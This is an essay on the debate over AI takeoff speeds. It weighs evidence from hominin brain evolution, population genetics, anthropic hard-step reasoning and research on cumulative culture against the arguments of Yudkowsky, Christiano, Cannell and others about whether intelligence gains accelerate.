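Yudkowsky says human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Chimpanzee brains average 405 ml, so the ratio is 3.3 for people today and 3.7 for Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. A ratio of four fits only a comparison with *Sahelanthropus*, the oldest species in the table. The error makes little difference to his conclusion that evolving from ape to human did not require a brain a hundred times as large.

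### Gradual growth or jumps?

If we take rough midpoints for the dates in the table, brain volume grew by about 23 ml per million years between *Sahelanthropus* and *Australopithecus afarensis*, 210 ml between *afarensis* and *Homo ergaster*, and 310 ml between *ergaster* and *Homo heidelbergensis*. Growth therefore accelerated twice in absolute terms but only once in percentage terms. The doubling time fell from 12 million years to 2 million, then stayed close to that, at about 2.3 million. These figures are only indicative, because the species do not form a single line of descent and some of the averages come from a handful of skulls.

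Two statistical studies reach a firmer result. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) compared models of how brain size relative to body size changed along the human family tree. The best model combined a steady trend towards larger brains with an accelerating pace of change, and scored −23.4 on a measure of fit where lower is better. A model with the trend but no acceleration scored −17.6, so the evidence for acceleration is fairly good. A model with acceleration but no trend scored −21.9, so the evidence for a trend in addition to acceleration is weak.

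*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined whether brains grew within species or when one species split from another. If brains grew mainly in jumps at these splits, the time between two named species would measure the wait for a jump rather than the speed of a steady search. The researchers collected brain volumes for 285 fossil individuals and separated changes within each species from differences between species. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and relationships.

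They found that relative brain size grew gradually within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. It grew fastest in Neanderthals. The number of splits in a species' ancestry did not predict its brain size. Body weight is the weakest part of the data, because 184 of the 285 individuals had no estimate. The researchers drew each missing weight at random from the range for similar fossils, but the results hardly changed when they filled the gaps by another method.

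Tattersall and colleagues interpret much the same skulls differently, describing brain growth as episodic and irregular. They argue that their field has long put too many different fossils into too few species, which would make a series of species replacements look like gradual change. Püschel and colleagues got similar results with several alternative classifications, but no analysis can include species that nobody has recognised yet.

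A third study, *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023), used the relationship between brain volume and general mental ability in 68 living primate species to estimate the ability of 68 extinct ones. Ability seems to have evolved in bursts, with the largest rise after the human line separated from the gorilla line about ten million years ago. This doesn't necessarily conflict with gradual growth within human species, because a few million years of gradual growth can look like a burst on the scale of the whole primate tree. The study also adds less evidence than it seems to, because its ability estimates for extinct species are derived from brain volumes.

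None of this work suggests that brain growth slowed before the last part of the Pleistocene. That supports Yudkowsky's description of the curve as linear or moderately superlinear, at least for brain size over time.

### Why did such expensive brains keep growing?

Over millions of years, our ancestors' brains grew and used more energy. Yudkowsky infers that better brain design made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain now uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and more thinking would bring little benefit, he reasons that the brain should shrink and leave the spare energy for the immune system or for raising children.

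Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on light than before. This happens only if more light is worth having. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will buy efficient bulbs and spend less.

An efficiency gain can also be wasted when something else is scarce. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a meal consists of a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes 1 unit of work. The first hot dog also takes 1 unit, and each one after that takes 1 unit more than the last. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 9 for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs. Even if buns took no work, 54 units wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. Similarly, a more efficient design for one part of the brain would not lead to more thinking if another part were very hard to expand. Since brains did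 grow, neither a lack of use for thought nor a bottleneck of this kind can have been severe.

This is a sound argument against very steep diminishing returns, but it says little about milder ones. Chu shows why with a model of families that gather food on a fixed area of land. A larger brain makes a family better at getting food, but the family also needs more food to live on, and it has more children if more is left over. In the simplest version of the model, the average brain grows if

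θ > κγ/ρ

where θ is the gain in food-getting productivity from each extra unit of brain and κ is the extra food that unit requires. The other two terms describe how strongly people want children (γ) and how much each child costs (ρ).

In this model, the invention of stone tools or cooking can start a long period of brain growth by raising θ, provided it benefits larger brains more than smaller ones. If every family gained equally, the population would grow until the extra food was gone, and large brains would have no advantage. Brain growth can also stop at the size where one more unit of brain is worth exactly the resources it requires. Chu assumes that each extra unit of brain is worth no more than the one before, and the model still reproduces the growth of human brains over the last ten million years. Brains can therefore grow for a long time under diminishing returns, as long as something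 keeps raising the value of thought. Tools, fire and language could all have done that, so it is hard to credit the growth to better brain design alone.

By the averages in the table, the *Homo sapiens* brain has shrunk by about 11% since the Pleistocene. This is awkward for the brain-budget argument, because if brain growth is evidence that the benefits of additional brain tissue outweighed its drawbacks, shrinkage is evidence that they no longer do. The shrinkage does not contradict the finding that brains grew ever faster within species, because that analysis stops at the end of the Pleistocene.

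Yudkowsky partly accepts this. The width of the birth canal may limit the size of babies' heads, but some people with large heads were born without endangering their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent times. In a footnote he adds that the returns on thought, or on brain size, may have levelled off significantly. People need not have become less intelligent, since a more efficient brain can do the same work with less tissue. But this levelling off is at the top of the curve, closest to where a human-level AI would start.

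### How small an improvement can spread?

Yudkowsky has another argument against steeply diminishing returns, which comes from population genetics. Say that the carriers of a new mutation have on average 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else. Most such mutations disappear by bad luck while they are still rare. The chance that one spreads to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation, is about 2s. If it does spread, the time it takes in a population of N individuals is about

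2 ln(N)/s generations

For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, this is 2 × 13.12/0.03, or about 875 generations. The table gives the results for smaller advantages in the same population, assuming 25 years per generation.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Average number of times it must arise | Generations to spread | Years to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 17 | 875 | 22,000 |
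| 0.3% | 0.6% | 167 | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 1,667 | 87,500 | 2.2 million |
| 0.003% | 0.006% | 16,667 | 875,000 | 22 million |

Population size matters much less than the advantage, because only its logarithm enters the formula. With 10,000 individuals instead of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage still takes 614 generations to spread. But a mutation with a thousandth of the advantage takes a thousand times as long to spread and has a thousandth of the chance. Yudkowsky concludes that if the benefit of each improvement to the brain had fallen very far, intelligence would have hardly evolved at all, rather than evolving slowly. The human line has existed for only six or seven million years, so a new mutation with an advantage of 0.003% would not have had time to spread.

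The formulas describe one new mutation at a time. But brain size depends on many genes, and selection can also raise it by making existing variants slightly more common, without any of them taking over the population. The limit is therefore less strict than it appears in the table.

A more serious problem is that the formulas set a minimum for how many extra offspring each mutation brings, but not for how much intelligence it adds. If people compete for mates and the cleverer of two rivals usually wins, a mutation might at first have to raise ability by 10% to bring 3% more offspring, because rivals differ widely. Later, rivals might be so evenly matched that a 1% gain has the same effect. Both mutations would spread equally fast, although the second adds only a tenth as much intelligence.

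Yudkowsky recognises this for runaway sexual selection, where everyone prefers whichever mate seems even slightly smarter. He says that to the extent this happened, we should lower our estimate of the returns that would carry over to a machine, though he considers it a strained way to find diminishing returns in the record. But competition for status or food can work the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on unusual mate preferences.

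The gain in offspring is also a poor measure of research ability, which is what matters for AI. A mutation that changes the brain can affect ability, and ability can affect the number of children, but a large effect on one need not mean a large effect on the other. Yudkowsky gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived and had one child. Reproductive success can also depend on being slightly better than one's neighbours, which brings no extra reward to a machine working on a scientific problem. The genetic evidence therefore doesn't settle how quickly intelligence grew per unit of selection, and it is even less informative about research ability.

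### Was selection getting stronger?

Competition between our ancestors probably depended increasingly on brains, so the interval argument is probably wrong to treat a million years as a fixed amount of selection. Yudkowsky points out that a contest between humans is much more likely than one between scorpions to be decided by better brains rather than better armour. He considers the possibility that selection on brains was a thousand times as strong after *Homo erectus* as before.

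Much smaller changes would be enough to alter the conclusion. We can count both intelligence and selection from *Australopithecus*, and assume that the steps to *Homo erectus* and then to *Homo sapiens* were equal gains in intelligence. If intelligence rises as a power *a* of total selection, as in the folded equations, we can calculate *a* for different assumptions about how strong selection was in the later step.

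| Selection after *Homo erectus*, compared with before | Selection in the later passage, in millions of years at the earlier strength | Implied a |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.8 | 1.55 |
| 1.8 times as strong | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10 times as strong | 18 | 0.37 |

Even a doubling in the strength of selection would put a below 1, too low for an explosion if research speed is proportional to intelligence. The values depend heavily on starting the count at *Australopithecus*, so they don't estimate the real returns, but they show that we can learn little from the dates unless we know how strong selection was.

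Fossils can't show whether each step from ape to human needed more evolution than the last. Brains would grow faster if selection became stronger or if each unit of selection achieved more, and the skulls would look the same in either case. Püschel and colleagues interpret the different rates at which brain size increased in different species as a sign of different intensities of selection, and reject the idea of a constant, gentle pressure towards larger brains. They also think the acceleration fits a feedback loop in which larger brains and things like social life, culture or language reinforced each other.

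Yudkowsky concedes that rising selection pressure could explain the moderately superlinear growth of brains even if the returns on selection were only linear. He therefore accepts that we cannot strongly conclude that improvements got easier as brains became more sophisticated. His main reply is that stronger selection would also imply a larger mental gap between humans and chimpanzees, since more selection would have gone into producing it. That follows if returns stayed roughly constant, but whether they did is the point in dispute.

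He has a better reply, which is that some mutations have to spread in sequence. If mutation B helps only those who already have A, selection can't do much for B until A has spread. At 875 generations each, there has been time for only about 300 such changes in strict sequence since our line separated from the chimpanzees'. Stronger selection can shorten each step and act on more independent mutations at once, but B still has to wait for A. Time is therefore a better measure of evolutionary effort than it first appears, at least for complex new adaptations.

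The anatomy of the brain fits this. Yudkowsky observes that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small adjustments, rather than a new organ. Similarly, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Yudkowsky nonetheless thinks that most of the difference from chimpanzees lies in how the brain processes information. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he argues that our ancestors would have become human much sooner if size alone had been enough. But a larger brain also needs more energy, and if the food supply limited brain growth, the increase in size could have taken just as long.

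### Why didn't other species catch up?

Yudkowsky also proposes a test that doesn't depend on dates. If returns on intelligence diminished strongly, the leading species would slow down and its rivals would catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, for instance, and none has poisons so much better that it dominates the rest. Humans have no such close rivals in intelligence, though with strongly diminishing returns, chimpanzees should have had time to acquire at least a simple language while our ancestors were developing full language.

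Until recently, though, humans had close competitors. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew separately, over the same period, in at least three lineages of *Homo*. Neanderthal brains reached an average of 1,415 ml before the species died out about 40,000 years ago. These lineages shared an ancestor that was already well ahead of chimpanzees, so they don't fully answer the question about chimpanzees. But 100,000 years ago, no single species was far ahead of all others in intelligence.

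Humans may also have caused their present lack of rivals. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that humans have caused mass extinctions, among which they include the extinctions of the other human species, and are now the dominant tool-users. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, it will usually find itself alone, whatever the returns on intelligence were.

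### Could we just have been lucky?

All these arguments assume that what happened on Earth is a fair sample of how evolution works, which Shulman and Bostrom question. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000. Everyone who considers the question would still live on a planet where it did appear. We therefore can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily or we were extraordinarily lucky.

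The same effect can hide how hard the individual steps were. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open two locks in sequence by trying random combinations. The first lock would take ten hours on average, and the second a hundred. He opens both in about one of every 2,000 attempts, and we hear only about the successes. How long did each lock take in those cases?

Burglars who open both locks within the hour spend about as long on the first as on the second, even though the second usually needs ten times as long. An hour is so short compared with the time each lock usually needs that the chance of opening either one is almost the same in every minute. Among the successes, all ways of dividing the hour between the first lock, the second lock and the time left over are therefore about equally likely. On average, each lock takes about 20 minutes and 20 minutes remain. If the second lock usually needed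 a million hours instead of a hundred, far fewer burglars would succeed, but their average times would be almost the same.

Hanson used a similar example with five locks, and the physicist Brandon Carter had earlier derived the result mathematically. They call a step "hard" if its expected time is longer than the period available. For life on Earth, that period is about 5.5 billion years, from the planet's formation until the Sun makes it uninhabitable. On planets where all the hard steps happen in time, they should be spread about evenly over the period, however much they differ in difficulty.

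The interval argument infers similar difficulty from similar durations. The passages to *Homo erectus* and to *Homo sapiens* were much too short for both to have been hard steps, in which case we could not have inferred from their lengths which was harder. With two hard steps, the average gap would be about 1.8 billion years, and with seven it would be about 700 million. Even with seven, the chance that a given pair of neighbouring steps falls within six million years of each other is less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that there has been at most one hard step since our ancestors separated from the chimpanzees'.

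There could still have been one hard step. Yudkowsky thinks the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for even that. He is right if the step could begin only with a creature like *Australopithecus*, because a hard step would usually take much longer. But perhaps any fairly clever animal could have taken it. Crows, elephants and octopuses became intelligent independently of us, so the step may have been possible for tens or hundreds of millions of years, with only our lineage taking it. It would be no coincidence that this happened recently, since nobody could ask about it until it had happened. Slides by Shulman list a hard step from the level of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses to the human level as one possibility consistent with the animal evidence.

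How seriously to take the worry that human intelligence required extreme luck depends on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Observers would find that they had evolved whether intelligence was very rare or common in their universe, so the fact that we evolved favours neither possibility. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. A universe full of intelligent life then becomes overwhelmingly more probable, and the worry about luck nearly disappears. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

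If there was one hard step, our ancestors may have passed it quickly by luck, so the time they took doesn't show how difficult it was. AI researchers could then meet an obstacle that the fossil record gave them no reason to expect. Yudkowsky replies that what is hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things, because half a wheel is of no use to an animal, yet people make them easily. In any case, luck could hide a single hard step but not a long series of steps, each harder than the last, because that many hard steps could not have happened by luck within six million years.

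## Did better brains or accumulated culture produce human technology?

Engineers landed people on the Moon using mathematics, chemistry and metalworking that others had developed over centuries. Hardly any of these engineers could have worked out even a small part of that knowledge alone, so better brains don't by themselves explain why humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not. Anyone who thinks they do will expect further improvements, in brains or in AI systems, to bring gains of a similar size.

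Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that passes between generations and builds up beyond what one person could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello are the best-known advocates of the view that it explains most of the gap between humans and other apes. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue in *The Gap is Social* that humans owe their advantage to pooling their brainpower rather than having more of it individually. They claim that a child raised alone on a desert island would think much like an ape, because the child could absorb culture but would have none around to learn from. Testing this would be unethical, so the evidence is indirect.

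The long gap between the first modern-sized brains and the first farms supports part of their view, because it shows that a modern brain is not enough to produce advanced technology. A modern brain may still be necessary, and we can't tell from the dates how much it contributes.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, young children should outdo apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each attempted the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in all. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes. The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else was looking at or trying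 to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
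| Following gaze and understanding intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did twice as well on the social ones. In one task, described in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The children copied her, while the apes tried to bite the tube or break it open.

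Learning by watching accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on social tasks, but the measure uses only three trials per participant. Without it, the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. That is still large, but children no longer score twice as high as chimpanzees.

The primatologist Frans de Waal objected that humans had tested both the children and the apes, so only the children were tested by their own species, which could matter a great deal in social tasks. Tomasello and Moll reply that in earlier studies with many of these tasks, apes did no better with ape partners than with human ones. The children were also shyer than the apes during testing. Another critic, the psychologist Robert Seyfarth, told the Los Angeles Times that apes might do better on social skills that matter to apes.

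The equal scores on physical tasks are harder to interpret than the social gap. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found they did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Tests on which monkeys, ravens and apes all score alike may be too coarse to reveal differences in general intelligence, so they can't show that toddlers and chimpanzees have equal amounts of it.

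The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. Wobber and colleagues (2014) found that children already led apes in social skills at age two and that this lead had grown by age four. Children and apes differed less in how their physical skills developed, which again fits the cultural account. However, Herrmann and colleagues noticed that their toddlers beat the apes on three of the four tasks about causes. They concede that the special human ability might be a general understanding of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Such an ability would also help a person inventing alone.

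Tomasello thinks cooperation depends on sharing a goal, and he and Moll describe a relevant experiment. An adult began a joint task or game with one of three young, human-raised chimpanzees, then suddenly stopped taking part. None of the chimpanzees ever tried to get the adult to start again, even when the task would have brought them food. In a parallel study of children aged 18 or 24 months, every child tried at least once. However, three chimpanzees are a very small sample.

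### Do other animals build on what they know?

Learning from others is only part of cumulative culture, because knowledge also has to build up. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last.

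According to Felix (2012), the student newspaper of Imperial College London, only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. Many of the children reached it within two and a half hours. CBS News, in *Why chimps didn't invent computers*, reports that five of the eight groups of children showed evidence of cumulative culture, whereas the successful chimpanzee's solution never spread to the others. The researchers trained some chimpanzees to demonstrate the solutions, but this did not seem to help. The children who got furthest tended to be those who had been taught, had copied others and had been helped, so the researchers concluded that these behaviours were crucial.

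No child in the experiment had tried the puzzle box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later ran that test and found that children could reach the last stage without help. If cumulative culture means going beyond what one individual could invent, the puzzle box did not test for it. The experiment still shows that children spread solutions much more readily than chimpanzees do, but part of the children's success may have come from being better at puzzles.

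One failed experiment does not show that apes have no cumulative culture. The primatologist Victoria Horner told National Geographic that chimpanzees can imitate and help one another but take longer to invent things and need more demonstrations (*Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*).

Recent research tends to support her. Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues (2026) report in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* that wild chimpanzees in Senegal also pass on skills by handing over tools and fruit. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* suggests that humans and other apes may differ mainly in how faithfully they copy and how often they invent and spread new behaviour. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* discusses a group of Japanese macaques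 that wash sweet potatoes. One team reviewed 50 years of research on these macaques and concluded that they have cumulative culture "at least in a simple form."

Perhaps the clearest case of improvement over generations comes from bighorn sheep, which few people think of as clever. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes sheep that people moved into areas where earlier populations had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades their migrations became longer and they got better at reaching fresh grass higher in the mountains. The same review notes that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years, and they still do. Over about the same time, human tools have gone from bronze axes to spacecraft.

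If sheep can accumulate a little knowledge, the human advantage is more like a large difference in degree than an ability no other species has. That matters for AI because a difference in degree leaves room for further gains of the same kind.

### Did Tasmanians lose technology?

Societies can also lose accumulated culture, and Tasmania is the standard example. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but both practices had become rare or absent by about 3,500 years ago.

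In 2004 Henrich explained the losses by the island's small population. In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most people fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight, and they become the next generation's models. The average skill in a population of N people changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much the copies vary. A larger population is more likely to include someone who improves on the original. If α is nine times β, a skill improves only with more than about 4,550 people, so 4,000 isolated islanders would slowly lose it. An easier skill, with α seven times β, needs only about 620. A small population would therefore keep its simple skills and lose the difficult ones.

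Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read think toolkits depend more on the environment than on population. People may give up a tool because they no longer need it, and Tasmanians had seals and shellfish to eat instead of fish. The losses also came thousands of years after the island was cut off. One island is too little evidence to show whether population was the cause. But no change in brains is needed to explain why Tasmanian technology differed so much from the mainland's.

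### A leap that happens only once

If culture made the difference, a smarter machine might achieve much less than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues, as Tyler did, that machines designing machines would continue a familiar process. He argues that even with a million times as many programmers, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold progress back, and that removing those limits would take the whole economy. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can grow explosively.

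In another essay, *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding calls the difference between humans and chimpanzees "zero-to-one" because humans went from no physics to physics, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Later generations can improve both but can't start them again. He concludes that a single AI system is unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else, because no single brain ever has.

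The engineer Jacob Cannell reaches a similar conclusion in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He thinks humans were the "foom", a nickname for a sudden intelligence explosion. In his view, human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, but language joined them into tribes, nations and civilisations. He thinks humans without culture are not much smarter than apes, and that the transition to culture can happen only once.

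One commenter on Cannell's post objected that Einstein was far more productive in science than an average person, although his brain did no more computation, and asked why better software could not give AI a similar advantage. Einstein also had access to much the same culture as his contemporaries, so the difference seems to lie in the individual. Cannell answered that science rewards whoever makes a discovery first, so famous scientists look further ahead of their rivals than they are. He also thinks that an early start and years of concentrated work explain much of the advantage of the best programmers. These replies account for part of the difference between individuals, but not all of it.

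Cannell argues that evolution has already made brains efficient, which leaves little room for a sudden improvement. Another commenter objected that someone could have made the same argument about apes shortly before humans surpassed them. Cannell can answer that language made the difference, but that answer works only if nothing comparable remains to be discovered.

### Yudkowsky argues with himself

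Yudkowsky anticipated this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he writes it out as an exchange between two sides and presents the cultural side fairly.

Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, so better brains may not deserve all the credit for human technology. The more we credit nuclear weapons to a large population or to writing, the less is left to credit to better brains. Yudkowsky compares this to a portfolio that is known to have gained 20% last year, where the more the shares gained, the less the bonds can have gained.

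Those who credit better brains call the cultural explanation silly, because writing and science need human brains. If brain implants transferred skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Culture and brainpower depend on each other, so their contributions can't simply be added together.

Those who credit culture accept this but point out that no single brain discovered and harnessed electricity. Speech and writing changed how thinking works by letting ideas accumulate across people and centuries. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, later minds can't gain anything by crossing it again.

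The reply most relevant to AI is that humans may be only 1% of the way to sharing knowledge fully. People can talk, but they can't transfer a complete skill to someone else or make thousands of copies of Einstein that read one another's minds. AI systems might be able to do both.

Proponents of the cultural explanation answer that the first 1% of knowledge sharing may have brought most of the benefit. In a population of 100 million, going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% could multiply what a civilisation achieves by more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand people who share 1% of what they know might then achieve more than 100 million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything might still achieve less than 100 million who share 1%.

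Yudkowsky gives two answers to this. First, in some systems even a slight loss at each step spoils the result, as when impurities absorb neutrons in a pile of uranium. Second, he asks why printing, and the Industrial Revolution that followed it, seem to have brought bigger gains than speech or writing if humans had crossed the main threshold long before. Printing is a good example because it changed how widely and accurately people shared knowledge without changing their brains. But about three centuries separate the printing press from the Industrial Revolution, and much else happened in that time, so it is hard to say how much of the later growth printing caused.

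### Is there a threshold for understanding?

The same dispute arises about what minds can understand. Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees can't represent some concepts that humans grasp, such as the number thirty-seven, at all. In *Schild's Ladder*, a 2002 novel by Greg Egan, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there are no superintelligences. Vinding similarly argues that a future AI could not be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a chimpanzee's, because humans already have theories of physics, evolution and economics that apply to any future machine.

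Yudkowsky finds this case for a one-time gain much weaker than the one based on communication. With enough paper and patience, a person who can't understand linear algebra could simulate by hand a machine that does understand it, but the understanding would be in the paper rather than the person. Being able to compute anything in principle requires so little that he suspects an immortal mouse could do it.

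Vinding also uses chess to argue that humans are closer to the ceiling than people assume. A beginner's rating is about 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and he cites estimates of about 3,600 for the best possible player. On that scale, a champion is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But chess has a ceiling because no one can improve on a perfect game, and scientific research has no known equivalent. Cannell argues that games like chess and Go are too simple to make use of a large brain. He thinks larger networks keep getting better at predicting the real world, with no limit in sight. If he is right, human performance in chess is weak evidence of how far human ability could be exceeded in other fields.

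Yudkowsky ends his exchange by observing that every invention is in a sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He accepts that our ancestors crossed thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is 99% of the way across any of them, and he doubts even more that no large thresholds remain. He admits that growth records alone can hardly settle the matter.

### How much does the last 1% matter?

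Whether the first or the last 1% of sharing matters more depends on how people use what they share. Suppose that 100 million people alive at the same time each have one idea and learn a certain share of everyone else's. Now suppose instead that each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and keeps a share c of what its parents knew. The total then settles at 1/(1−c) units.

| Share passed on | Ideas per person, with sharing among 100 million people | Units of knowledge in the long run, with sharing between generations |
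|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 million | 1.01 |
| 50% | 50 million | 2 |
| 90% | 90 million | 10 |
| 99% | 99 million | 100 |
| 100% | 100 million | No limit |

In the middle column, the first 1% of sharing multiplies each person's ideas by a million, and the next 98% multiplies them by only 99. This is the cultural side's point, and Yudkowsky's comparisons hold too. A thousand people who share perfectly have a thousand ideas each, while 100 million people with 1% sharing have a million each. In the right-hand column, the first 1% has almost no effect, and the last 1% removes the limit.

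Even with perfect transmission, knowledge in the right-hand column grows only at a constant rate of one unit per generation. For exponential growth, existing knowledge has to help people discover more. Suppose each generation discovers new knowledge equal to 5% of everything its parents knew. If it also keeps 94% of what they knew, the total shrinks by 1% per generation. If it keeps 96%, the total grows by 1% and doubles every 70 generations. At 98% it doubles every 23 generations, and at 100% every 14. Knowledge grows only if the growth factor per generation is above 1, as with k in a nuclear pile, and shrinks if it is below 1.

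These figures are invented, but they show how both sides could be right about human history. If a slight improvement in the brain raised transmission from 94% to 96%, knowledge would grow instead of shrinking. Over enough generations, the descendants would have spacecraft while their relatives still had stones. Better brains would have started the growth, and culture would have produced nearly all of the difference between the two groups. The size of that difference would reflect how long knowledge had been building up, not how much better the brain had become. Printing could still have a large effect long after the threshold was crossed, since going from 96% to 98% triples the rate of growth.

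### Machines that copy what they learn

If individual brains account for most of human success, one better-designed AI system should be able to achieve a great deal by itself, and improving its design again should bring further large gains. If culture accounts for most of it, progress should depend more on how many systems work together, how well they share what they learn, and how much existing knowledge they can use.

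Even under the cultural account, an AI could start with more knowledge than the child on the desert island. Cannell points out that developers train AI systems on human writing, so these systems begin with much of what people have accumulated. He also expects them to think much faster than people and to keep absorbing knowledge indefinitely. He thinks these two differences will bring "enormous transformation," though probably not within the days or hours of the scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky.

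Software also copies far more accurately than people do. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes α zero, so no skill is ever lost, even in a tiny population. But it also makes β zero, because without variation nobody improves on the best. A million copies that all try the same approach would add little. Cannell acknowledges this problem, noting that high training costs lead to many instances of only a few minds. Copies can still try different things, but people or other systems have to give them different tasks.

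A commenter on Cannell's post thought that the easiest gains would come from collaboration. People can't read every research paper or learn every new piece of software, but groups of AIs doing research might share nearly all of that knowledge. Cannell agreed with much of this but saw an obstacle. In 2023, the chips that ran AI systems were very efficient at training them on what people had already written, but much less efficient at helping them gather their own experience. Copying can spread a discovery quickly only after some system has made it.

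In the 5% example, raising transmission from 96% to 100% cuts the doubling time from 70 generations to 14, or from about 1,750 years to about 350 with human generations of 25 years. If AI systems could also do a generation's worth of research in one year, knowledge would double every 14 years. If they could do it in a month, knowledge would double in little more than a year. But if the research depended on experiments that still took 25 years, faster thinking would not reduce the 350 years. Growth is exponential in each case. For doubling times to keep shrinking, the growing stock of knowledge would also have to raise the 5% or shorten the time each round of research takes.

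## Is AI development enough like human evolution for the comparison to hold?

Human abilities grew very fast by the standards of natural selection, whether the main cause was brains or culture. But people build AI systems by a different process, so AI need not follow the same course. Two objections to the comparison have drawn the most discussion. Christiano thinks human technology appeared so abruptly because natural selection had not been selecting for it, whereas AI developers select for useful systems all along. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the leap happened because animals lose almost everything they learn when they die, and culture reduced that loss. He argues that AI training has no comparable loss to reduce.

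Christiano and Pope object mainly to the idea of a jump, and their objections leave acceleration possible. Christiano still expects AI to improve AI explosively, and Pope accepts that AI doing AI research could cause a fast takeoff.

### A change in what selection favours

Christiano made his objection in the same 2018 essay as his doubling test. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, he took over from Hanson as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff.

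A chimpanzee's success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up knowledge over generations. Selection therefore did little to improve these abilities in our ape ancestors, and fairly simple changes might have improved them a great deal. Once these abilities began to affect how many children our ancestors had, selection would have started to act on them directly, and the abilities could then have risen quickly from a very low level.

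Natural selection also can't favour a trait because it will benefit distant descendants. It acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group would gain a lot if everyone did so. So our ancestors could have gone a long time without an ability that later let their descendants take over the world.

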